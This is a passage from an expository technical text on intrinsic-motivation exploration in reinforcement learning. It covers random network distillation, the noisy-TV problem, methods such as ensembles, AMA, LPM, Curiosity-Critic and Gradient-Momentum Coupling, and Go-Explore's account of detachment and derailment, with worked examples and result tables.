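The rewards need normalising too. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), which also combines intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, reports that fixed scales from 0.001 to 1 worked badly because the size of the intrinsic reward changed during training. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by the spread of the intrinsic returns, as in the 54-environment study. These returns never end, so they can't be computed in full. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the solution of using a discounted sum of past rewards instead of future ones. A later curiosity method, *BYOL-Explore* (2022), normalises its rewards similarly.

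### Two values, and a return that continues after death

Burda and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that also learns a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. They used separate value functions for the game score and the bonus and added the two estimates. This let them use a discount factor of 0.999 for the game score and 0.99 for the bonus. Rewards in the game can be hundreds of steps apart, and a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value with a factor of 0.999 but only 5% with 0.99.

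Separate values also let the two returns end at different times. The extrinsic return stops at game over, as usual, but the intrinsic return is "non-episodic", meaning it continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues explain why with the example of a player called Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay the beginning, which is dull. An agent whose intrinsic return ended at game over would treat the same failure as the loss of all future novelty, and might never attempt the manoeuvre.

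Suppose staying safe is worth 2 in future intrinsic reward. A jump succeeds one time in five and leads to a room worth 5, and a failed jump ends the game. If the return stops when the game ends, the jump is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the agent stays where it is. If the return continues into a new game worth 1.5, the jump is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2, so the agent jumps.

The return for the game score should be episodic, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die, and repeat this forever. OpenAI's researchers once made it non-episodic by accident, through a bug that set an array to zero. They found the bug only after wondering why the value estimates for the score looked periodic.

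Without extrinsic reward, agents with non-episodic returns found more rooms than agents whose returns ended at game over. One run reached 21 rooms. When the agents also received the game score, non-episodic returns still led to more rooms, but the average score was about the same. Using two value functions did not help by itself. When the intrinsic and extrinsic returns both ended at game over, a single value function did slightly better.

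Raising the discount factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved results, but doing the same for the bonus made them worse. These comparisons are noisy. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten random seeds instead of five, the results were very different. They think this is because a run depends heavily on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

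### Scores and rooms

The main comparison covered six Atari games with sparse rewards. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, nearly ten times as many as DQN used. The table shows average scores at the end of training. The "next-screen error" agent predicted the features of the next screen.

| Game | RND | PPO without bonus | Next-screen error | Previous best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
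| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND beat the human average in three games. However, PPO without a bonus also did so in Gravitar, and the other curiosity reward did almost as well as RND in Venture. The best evidence for RND in particular comes from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, though an earlier method had scored nearly twice as much as RND in Private Eye.

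Larger runs did better in Montezuma's Revenge. A curiosity reward fades, so the policy has to learn to use it before it disappears. Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel to train the policy on more data, but trained the predictor on only part of that data so that the reward didn't fade faster. With 1,024 copies, the average score was 10,070, and each run found between 20 and 22 rooms. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run out of ten found all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, with a score of 17,500.

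In 2018 this was a record for an agent that had no human demonstrations and no access to the game's internal state. Methods with an explicit memory of where the agent has been, such as Go-Explore and Never Give Up, have since scored higher.

The bonus may explain only part of the result. In the benchmark by Ali Taïga and colleagues, the pseudo-count bonus from 2016 reached 5,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and the newer bonuses, including RND, did no better. But they tested RND's bonus without the other techniques in the 2018 paper, and their limit of 200 million frames may also have disadvantaged it.

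### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The bonus spiked highest when the agent picked up the torch, with smaller spikes when it lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past an obstacle or picked up an object.

Once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often stayed near something dangerous, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that such states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. An agent can stand on a safe ledge for thousands of frames, but it rarely spends long in the air above a skull, so the predictor gets few examples of that state to learn from and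 its error there stays high. The non-episodic return probably contributes, since an agent that dies loses little future bonus.

RND also failed to make agents plan ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening doors that are easier to find. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and agents found the strategy only rarely, by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND is good enough for local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not for coordinating decisions over a long time.

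### Making the bonus follow the visit count

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, identify two inconsistencies in RND's bonus. Before training, every state is equally new, but the bonuses differ because the random networks' outputs happen to be further apart on some states than on others. After long training, the bonuses are all small and no longer reflect how often the agent has visited each state.

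Distributional RND (DRND) uses many fixed random targets. Each time the agent visits a state, the predictor trains on the output of one randomly chosen target. It can't match them all, so its best prediction after $n$ visits is the average of the $n$ outputs it has trained on. This average tends to approach the mean of all the targets' outputs as $n$ grows, so its distance from that mean contains information about $n$.

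Suppose half the targets output +1 for a state and half output −1, so that their mean is 0. After one visit, the predictor's best output is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After four visits, the expected square of the average is 0.25, and after a hundred it is 0.01. In general it is $1/n$. Yang and colleagues take a square root to get an estimate of $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which Strehl and Littman's count bonus falls:

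$$b_2(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat f(x)^2 - \mu(x)^2}{B_2(x) - \mu(x)^2}}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the target outputs and $B_2(x)$ is the mean of their squares. The estimate is unreliable when $n$ is small. In the example, the average after four visits is exactly 0 with probability 3/8, which would make the state look completely familiar. DRND therefore adds a second bonus, the squared distance between the predictor's output and $\mu(x)$, which has more influence early in training.

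On 100 small artificial datasets, DRND's bonuses were closer to uniform than RND's before training and closer to $1/\sqrt n$ afterwards, although results varied widely between datasets. Yang and colleagues also report higher scores than RND in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. They got a large improvement in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and the bonus becomes a penalty for actions that the data don't cover. On six maze tasks, DRND averaged 76.0 and RND 60.9, but the RND figure came from another group's experiments.

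Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, replace the set of targets with a normal distribution and draw a new target output from it at each visit. The bonus is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the mean of the distribution. They show that the bonus is at most $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution, plus a term for how far the predictor is from its ideal average. When $\sigma^2$ is zero, the method is the same as RND. The count term falls as $1/n$, faster than DRND's $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Kolter and Ng's result rules out a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's for a bonus that shrinks this fast.

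Fang and colleagues report an average score of 8,238 in Montezuma's Revenge, against 6,829 for DRND and 5,494 for RND. Their score is only slightly higher than the 8,152 that RND scored in 2018. Their PPO agent without a bonus scored 0, while Burda and colleagues' scored 2,497, so the two sets of experiments differ in more than the bonus. Fang and colleagues also list standard errors of zero for RND and DRND in this game, which is hard to believe for an average over 100 episodes.

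Targets of this kind are also used in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to behave like an expert. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) uses two predictors that share one set of random targets. One estimates how common a situation is in the expert's behaviour, the other estimates how common it is in the agent's own, and the reward combines the two estimates.

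### Low error in places the agent has never been

There is some evidence for the worry that the predictor might generalise too well. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points on a circle. The error was low on the circle, as it should be, but it was also low inside the circle, where there were no training points. An agent rewarded for this error would have little reason to explore the middle.

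They trace the problem to the combination of the two networks. The error remains only where the target varies in ways that are hard for the predictor to learn, and the same patterns tend to be easy for both networks when they share an architecture. OpenAI had recommended a shared architecture so that the predictor would be able to represent the target. Sharing an architecture therefore removes one unwanted source of error, but it can also remove some of the error that signals novelty.

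Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with random cosine waves, and a bandwidth $\alpha$ sets how quickly the waves vary with the input. For two inputs a distance $d$ apart, the correlation between their target outputs is $\exp(-d^2/2\alpha^2)$. At a distance of 1, this is 0.61 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.0003 when $\alpha = 0.25$, so with the smaller bandwidth, the predictor can learn almost nothing about one input from the other. Too small a bandwidth makes the bonus noisy, and too large a bandwidth blurs the boundary between visited and unvisited areas.

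Agents trained with this target kept improving in Montezuma's Revenge after RND and DRND had levelled off. In the main experiments, Jeong and colleagues had to tune both the bandwidth and the weight of the bonus for the task. They later set the bandwidth from the typical distance between data points, and three candidate values were enough to match the best tuned result on all 17 offline datasets they tested.

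## The noisy-TV problem and the methods built to escape it

Random network distillation avoids one kind of randomness because it doesn't predict the future. Most other fixes still predict it, but try to separate the errors that more experience would remove from those it wouldn't. The classic demonstration of the problem comes from the 54-environment study. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen randomness trap an agent in any of their games, so they added a television to their nine-room maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel.

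The television slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, but in long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal every time. These agents also received the maze's extrinsic reward, so they had a reason to leave the television that a purely curious agent would lack.

A better world model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the television has 30 equally likely channels. A perfect model gives each one a probability of 1/30, so every switch still has a surprisal of log 30, or about 3.4. The average surprisal under a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy. Burda and colleagues add that even in a deterministic environment, a model can leave the same permanent error if it is too simple, learns badly or sees only part of the environment.

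### Noise in the room and noise on demand

Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish two versions of the problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. State noise occurs whatever the agent does, like a television that is already on. Action-triggered noise occurs when the agent takes a particular action, such as changing the channel with a remote control. ICM can learn to ignore state noise, as it did with the white noise in Doom. But a sudden change of channel is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so representing the screen helps the inverse model infer the agent's action.

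Action-triggered noise also occurs in ordinary games. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues report that an agent with inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. They expect similar traps outside games, such as a warehouse robot that stops to watch another robot whose goal it doesn't understand.

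### What the agent earns

Suppose the squared error on a corridor is 1 on the agent's first visit and halves with each later visit. The error on the television is always 0.25, as with the coin toss. The table compares a reward for error with a reward for improvement, which is the fall in average error from each visit.

| Visits | Corridor, total for error | Television, total for error | Corridor, total for improvement | Television, average total for improvement |
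|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 25.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under a reward for error, the corridor never yields more than 2 in total. The television gives 0.25 per visit, so it reaches that total after 8 visits and continues to give reward after that. The agent has a reason to switch before its fourth visit to the corridor, which would earn only 0.125. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching television forever has a return of 25.

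An agent rewarded for improving its predictions earns a total of 1 from the corridor and an average of 0 from the television. It might measure a gain or a loss on any single visit to the television, because some random pictures happen to be closer to the prediction than others. These gains and losses cancel out on average, but if a designer replaces every negative reward with zero, the television's average reward becomes positive again.

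### Disagreement within an ensemble

The disagreement within a deep ensemble can itself serve as a reward. The agent trains several world models and earns the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $f_i(s_t, a_t)$ is model $i$'s prediction of what follows when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Pathak proposed this reward with two other colleagues in 2019. Suppose five models have each seen a few tosses of a coin and predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.04. After thousands of tosses, they all predict about 0.5 and the variance is close to zero, even though each model has an average squared error of 0.25.

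Rewarding epistemic uncertainty has good theoretical support. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a bonus for information gain falls to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment. A bonus that never fades can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. But computing information gain exactly is usually infeasible. An ensemble is one of several approximations that Caron and colleagues discuss, and it takes a lot of compute because the agent has to train and run every model in it.

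Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested ensembles in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with four or six rooms. One action, which otherwise did nothing, replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. The ensemble agents explored about as well with this television as without it. In Super Mario and Space Invaders, the extra action showed random photographs in place of the next frame, and the ensemble failed. In Mario, it did even worse when the action showed random pixels instead.

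They think the estimate of epistemic uncertainty breaks down when the trap contains many different states. One likely reason is that each random picture is also the starting point for the next prediction. The models have never seen that picture before, so they may disagree about what follows it.

Random network distillation performed badly in all three environments when the television was present, although researchers had usually assumed it was robust. The result confirms that the method handles images that look different every time poorly.

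### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own solution is to predict how large the error will be and subtract it. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) has one network with two outputs. One is the expected next observation, $\hat\mu_{t+1}$, and the other is a variance for each pixel, which together form the matrix $\hat\Sigma_{t+1}$. The reward is

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lambda\, \mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma_{t+1})$$

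where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances and $\lambda$ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The method needs only one extra output from one network, so it is much cheaper than an ensemble.

For a single pixel with error $e$ and predicted variance $v$, the training loss is

$$\frac{e^2}{v} + \kappa \log v$$

The first term makes the network raise $v$ where its errors are large. The second keeps it from treating every error as noise. The average loss is lowest when $v$ equals the mean squared error divided by $\kappa$. On the coin toss with $\kappa = 1$, the network learns a variance of 0.25, and the average reward is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ when $\lambda = 1$. In the Mario and Space Invaders tests, $\lambda$ was 2, so a television whose noise the network had learned perfectly would give the agent an average reward of $-0.25$ per visit.

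In both games, AMA did far better than the other methods when there was a television. Without one, it did worse than RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity, probably because it predicted raw pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also added the subtraction to inverse-dynamics features, and this agent escaped the trap in Bank Heist.

The settings can determine whether the method works at all. In MiniGrid, most of each observation hardly varies, and the network tended not to predict noise. The table shows how many new states AMA agents found there with $\lambda = 1$, in tests with an early version of the code.

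| $\kappa$ | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

The theoretically natural setting, $\kappa = 1$, failed almost completely. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the best predicted variance is ten times the true one. Mavor-Parker and colleagues compensated for overestimates by keeping the reward between 0 and 1. In Mario, the setting that took the agent furthest without a television did worst with one, so it is hard for a designer to choose the right values without knowing what noise to expect.

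They also acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to be accurate. The variance estimate may be unreliable on data that differs from the training data, and a curious agent spends much of its time looking for such data.

### Measuring learning progress

Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement avoids having to estimate the noise. In the form given by *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), the reward is

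$$r_t = \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta_t) - \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the world model's parameters before and after an update. The agent has to score a transition again after the model has already seen it. A model that learns only from the sequence in its context makes each prediction before it sees the outcome, so its ordinary prediction errors can't supply this reward in general.

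A progress reward can also make the noisy TV attractive again if it compares the model's error on the same transition before and after training on it. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a coin toss, sees heads, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1. Its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, an apparent gain of 0.0475. If the next toss is tails, the prediction moves back to 0.495 and the apparent gain is 0.0575. Every toss brings a reward, although the model never gets better at predicting the next one. To avoid this, the agent has to measure progress on observations that the model hasn't just trained on.

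### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), does this with two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. Both train once every $N$ steps. After update number $\tau$, the dynamics model's error on a new observation is

$$\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)} = \log\left(\frac{1}{D}\,\big\lVert o_{t+1} - f_\theta^{(\tau)}(o_t, a_t)\big\rVert^2\right)$$

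Here $o_t$ is an observation, $D$ is the number of values in it, and $f_\theta^{(\tau)}$ is the dynamics model. The agent stores each error in a fixed-size queue, together with the observation and action that led to it. At the next update, the error model $g_\phi$ trains on the queue, whose errors come from before that update. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

$$r_t = g_\phi^{(\tau)}(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$$

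The reward stays at zero until the queue is full. Once the model has learned all it can about a television, the new error is sometimes above the expected error and sometimes below it, and the reward averages zero.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. If an update halves the error, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.01 to 0.005. The corridor would therefore keep giving 0.69 for as long as each update halved its error, but a real network's error eventually stops falling. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random, LPM's rewards for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to do so, and during that time they differed between the two kinds.

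Hou and colleagues also prove a relationship with information gain. They assume that observations have independent, normally distributed noise, and that the likelihood of a dataset depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\log p(\text{data} \mid \theta) = -c \log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

The theorem compares the average log error under the agent's earlier beliefs, $p(\theta)$, with the log error of parameters $\theta_D$ that fit the new data well:

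$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta)\big] - \log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta_D) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{IG}$$

IG is the information gain, and $c$ is half the number of observations in the simplest case. The left side is an idealised version of the LPM reward. Under the assumption about likelihood, it equals $1/c$ times the gap between the log-likelihood of the data under $\theta_D$ and the average log-likelihood under the earlier beliefs. The log-likelihood under $\theta_D$ is at least the average log-likelihood under the updated beliefs. The average under the earlier beliefs is at most $\log p(\text{data})$, because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The difference between these two bounds equals the information gain.

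The theorem also shows that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, that the converse holds. Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem's inequality doesn't prove that the reward rises with the information gain. With $c = 1$, an information gain of 1 could come with a reward of 5, and a gain of 2 with a reward of 3. The theorem prevents the reward from understating the information gain but not from greatly overstating it.

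The assumptions also fit the noisy-TV problem badly, because they require the noise to be the same size everywhere. In a maze with one television, the noise is concentrated in one place. Hou and colleagues say the effect of dropping the assumptions is hard to analyse, and point to their experiments instead.

### Mazes and mountain cars

The main exploration test used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 visitable states and ten runs per method. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most states in both, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, EDT, which rewards states far from those already visited in the episode, visited the most, 1,276. LPM's overall average implies that it was only slightly behind, at about 1,269. LPM also visited more states with the noisy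 wall than without it, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

The second test was a version of MountainCar, in which an agent drives a car in a valley and the state is only the car's position and speed. Hou and colleagues added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of its state. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins the agent visited, with five runs per method. EME in the table is another bonus based on distances between states. The last column gives the drop in coverage as a share of the coverage without noise.

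| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the other six methods had higher coverage without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over the ensemble is uncertain, because the difference was only 6 percentage points and LPM's coverage varied by 14.6 points between runs. The result for inverse-dynamics features is much clearer. They were nearly the best without noise and the worst with it, which is expected when the agent controls the noise.

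In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. So LPM can also help where sparse rewards are the main difficulty. Hou and colleagues ran every method in these comparisons themselves, and independent results would be more convincing.

### A learned noise floor

The ideal reward in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) is the change in the model's prediction error over every transition the agent has visited, because training on one transition can improve or damage predictions elsewhere. Checking the whole history at every step would take too much computation. But if later improvements count as much as earlier ones, nearly all the terms in the total reward cancel, leaving for each visit the model's error at the time minus its error on the same transition at the end of training.

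The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The critic trains on the world model's error just after each update, and the reward is

$$r_t = e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - \hat b(s_t, a_t)$$

where $e$ is the current error and $\hat b$ is the critic's estimate. With a perfect critic, the corridor would yield 2 in total and the television nothing on average. Setting $\hat b$ to zero gives Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward. Replacing it with the error just after the update gives a one-step version of his second.

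This resembles AMA's subtraction, but the critic's estimate also includes errors that this particular world model could never remove, for example because the network is too small. If the critic underestimates the noise, the reward stays high and the agent returns, which gives the critic more data so it can correct its estimate.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a 30 × 30 grid. Cells in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 bits, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

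| Reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the patterns | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| True noise level supplied | 1.74 |

One-step improvement did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang say this is because an estimate from a single observation is unreliable, though the false progress in the coin example may also have contributed. RND failed when it received the random patterns but did fairly well when it received only the agent's position. Visit counts did badly because they reward cells equally whether or not there is anything to learn in them.

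Random movement was a strong baseline on this grid, which had no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang didn't compare the method with ensembles and haven't yet tested it in a more complex environment.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

All of these methods judge learning by the model's predictions. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) argues that changes in loss can miss learning. A network's loss sometimes stays flat for a long time before dropping abruptly, and sometimes rises before the network improves. A reward for falling loss would be zero during the flat period and negative during the rise, even if the network was learning something useful internally.

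They measure changes in the parameters instead. The gradient for an observation gives the direction in which each parameter would have to move to change the loss on it. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. If a parameter's last four gradients were +1, +1, +1 and +1, their average is 1. If they were +1, −1, +1 and −1, as they might be with a television, the average is 0. Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC) multiplies the new gradient $g_i$ by the momentum $m_i$ for each of the $d$ parameters:

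$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\frac{g_i\, m_i}{s_i}\right|$$

The scale $s_i$ keeps parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the sum. The absolute value gives credit to observations whether they oppose or reinforce the current direction of learning.

In one experiment, an agent chose between four groups of images with 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% random labels. When rewarded for prediction error, it chose the noisiest group far too often, whereas with GMC it chose the four groups nearly equally often. The classifier didn't learn noticeably faster with GMC than with equal sampling, so the experiment is stronger evidence that GMC resists noise than that it explores efficiently.

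A test in MiniGrid gave stronger evidence. The agent had to pass through two, three, four or six rooms, and Blad and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. They kept ICM's networks and replaced only its prediction-error reward with GMC. With six rooms, ICM had almost no advantage over an agent without curiosity, while the GMC version still solved the task.

These rooms had no television, but the agent saw only what was in front of it, so the forward model couldn't predict what a turn would reveal. ICM kept rewarding turns, and in the largest environment the agent spent most of its steps turning. Burda and colleagues had warned in 2018 about this permanent error from partial observation.

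GMC needed little extra computation, running at about 2,500 steps per second compared with 2,600 for ICM. But Blad and colleagues admit that they haven't tested their main objection to loss-based rewards. In their controlled experiments, GMC ranked the groups of images in the same order as a simple measure of falling loss did. They also didn't compare GMC with LPM.

### How far the problem is solved

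Several methods can now keep an agent from being trapped by a television in a small test environment, but it is much less clear whether any of them works reliably elsewhere. AMA agents were almost unaffected by the television in their designers' grid world, but lost 60% of their coverage in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test. Ensembles worked in MiniGrid but failed in Mario. The evidence for LPM, Curiosity-Critic and GMC comes from the researchers who proposed them, and none of those researchers has run all three in the same environment.

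A reward that resists noise can still lead to poor exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) judge a policy by how well its experience can stand in for what the agent would have seen under other policies. They construct one simple environment in which the best policies for particular count-based, prediction-error, empowerment and information-gain rewards all do worse by this criterion than another available policy.

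Learning progress has a further limit as a reward, because not everything an agent can learn is useful. Blad and colleagues note that GMC doesn't distinguish learning that helps with a task from memorisation. An agent rewarded for progress might ignore static and still spend all its time watching a television that kept showing new films.

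## Go-Explore, Never Give Up and the curiosity reward that runs out

A curiosity reward has to fade once the agent has nothing left to learn, or it will keep distracting the agent from the task. But the reward for visiting a place can also fade before the agent has explored what lies beyond it. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this a fundamental limitation of earlier methods, because once a state is no longer new, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it might lead somewhere unexplored.

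Fading also leaves the agent's value estimates out of date. Suppose a room gives a count bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$th visit. The first four bonuses are 1.00, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50, which average 0.70, but the fifth is only 0.45. An estimate based on that average is more than 50% too high, and the error spreads to every state from which the agent can reach the room. By the time the agent has corrected its estimate, the bonus has fallen again. Badia and colleagues note that designers therefore have to match the agent's learning speed to the speed at which the bonus fades.

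### Detachment and derailment

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes intrinsic reward as a resource that the agent consumes. It proposes two reasons why curious agents fail on hard games. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising area because it has used up the intrinsic reward on the way there. In derailment, the agent tries to return to a promising state, but its exploratory actions interrupt the return.

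The Go-Explore paper illustrates detachment with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes, one to the west and one to the east. Suppose each maze is a corridor of 20 rooms with the same count bonus. The agent first goes west and explores half the corridor. Random moves then take it east, where it explores all 20 rooms. The table shows the bonus for the next visit to a room, assuming the agent visits each room it explores about 100 times.

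| Stage | West, rooms 1–10 | West, rooms 11–20 | East, rooms 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the west explored | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All of the east explored | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At the last stage, walking to the far end of the west maze would earn a total reward of 11, compared with 2 for the east maze. But the agent's network has been training on the east for a long time and has probably forgotten both the route west and the reward at the end of it. The agent would have to find the route again from the start. The first ten rooms in the west now give a tenth of their original reward, no more than the rooms in the east, so the agent has no incentive to choose them.

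Detachment comes from combining a fading bonus with a network that forgets. An agent with an accurate table of counts and values would still have the west maze recorded as worth 11 after the bonus faded. Ecoffet and colleagues considered using a replay buffer, a store of past steps on which the agent continues to train, but it would have to be very large, and large buffers make training unstable. Letting the bonus grow back over time might only make the agent repeat the same cycle.

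Derailment comes from the random actions that most agents use to discover new states. Suppose reaching a promising room takes 100 exact moves, and any random action ruins the attempt. An agent that acts randomly on 5% of its steps will get there on about 0.6% of its tries. At 1%, it will succeed 37% of the time, but it will then take only about one random action in its next 100 steps, so it will hardly explore the new area. Designers often start with many random actions and reduce them during training, but then the agent only becomes able to reach distant rooms once it has almost stopped exploring.

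### Evidence for the two hypotheses

Ecoffet and colleagues offered both explanations as hypotheses in 2019 and again in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The later paper contains some direct evidence for derailment. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. An agent with a count bonus never earned the task's reward in a billion frames.

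To find out why, the researchers compared how often the agent touched the object with one side of its gripper and how often it closed both sides around it. The agent gripped the object at least once in all 20 runs. In 18 of them, however, it gripped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though the bonus was highest for the states with the lowest counts. In one of the other two runs, the agent lifted the object, but less than a tenth as often as it gripped it. In the last run, it never lifted the object.

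So the agent had found the important states and had a strong incentive to return, but it rarely managed to. Derailment would explain this, but the policy could also have been slow to learn a difficult movement for some other reason. A better test would vary only the number of random actions on the way back to a grip. The evidence for detachment is weaker still, because it is mainly reasoning like the two-maze example and the success of an algorithm designed to prevent detachment.

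### How Go-Explore works

That algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has found. On Atari it shrinks each frame to a tiny greyscale thumbnail, 11 pixels by 8 in the 2019 version, and treats all frames with the same thumbnail as one "cell". For each cell, the archive stores the actions that led there, the score, the number of steps and a saved copy of the game's state. The search then repeats four steps:

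1. Choose a cell from the archive. Cells with few visits, or that recently led to new cells, have a higher chance, and no cell's chance ever falls to zero.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way. In the Atari experiments, the program simply loads the saved game.
3. Explore from there with random actions for 100 frames, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the search has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old record.

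This phase uses no neural network and no intrinsic reward. Visit counts affect only where the next round of exploration starts, so the algorithm has no value function to update as the counts change. In the two-maze example, room 10 of the west maze would stay in the archive while the search explored the east maze, and the search would eventually return to it.

The result is a list of actions that works only if the game responds identically every time. A second phase, called robustification, turns this list into a policy that can cope with randomness. The agent starts near the end of the recorded route and trains with PPO until it scores at least as well as the recording from that point. The starting point then moves back in small steps until the agent can play the whole route from the beginning. Robustification succeeded in 40% of attempts with a single recording and in all five attempts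 with ten recordings from different searches.

### Scores, and the objection about saved games

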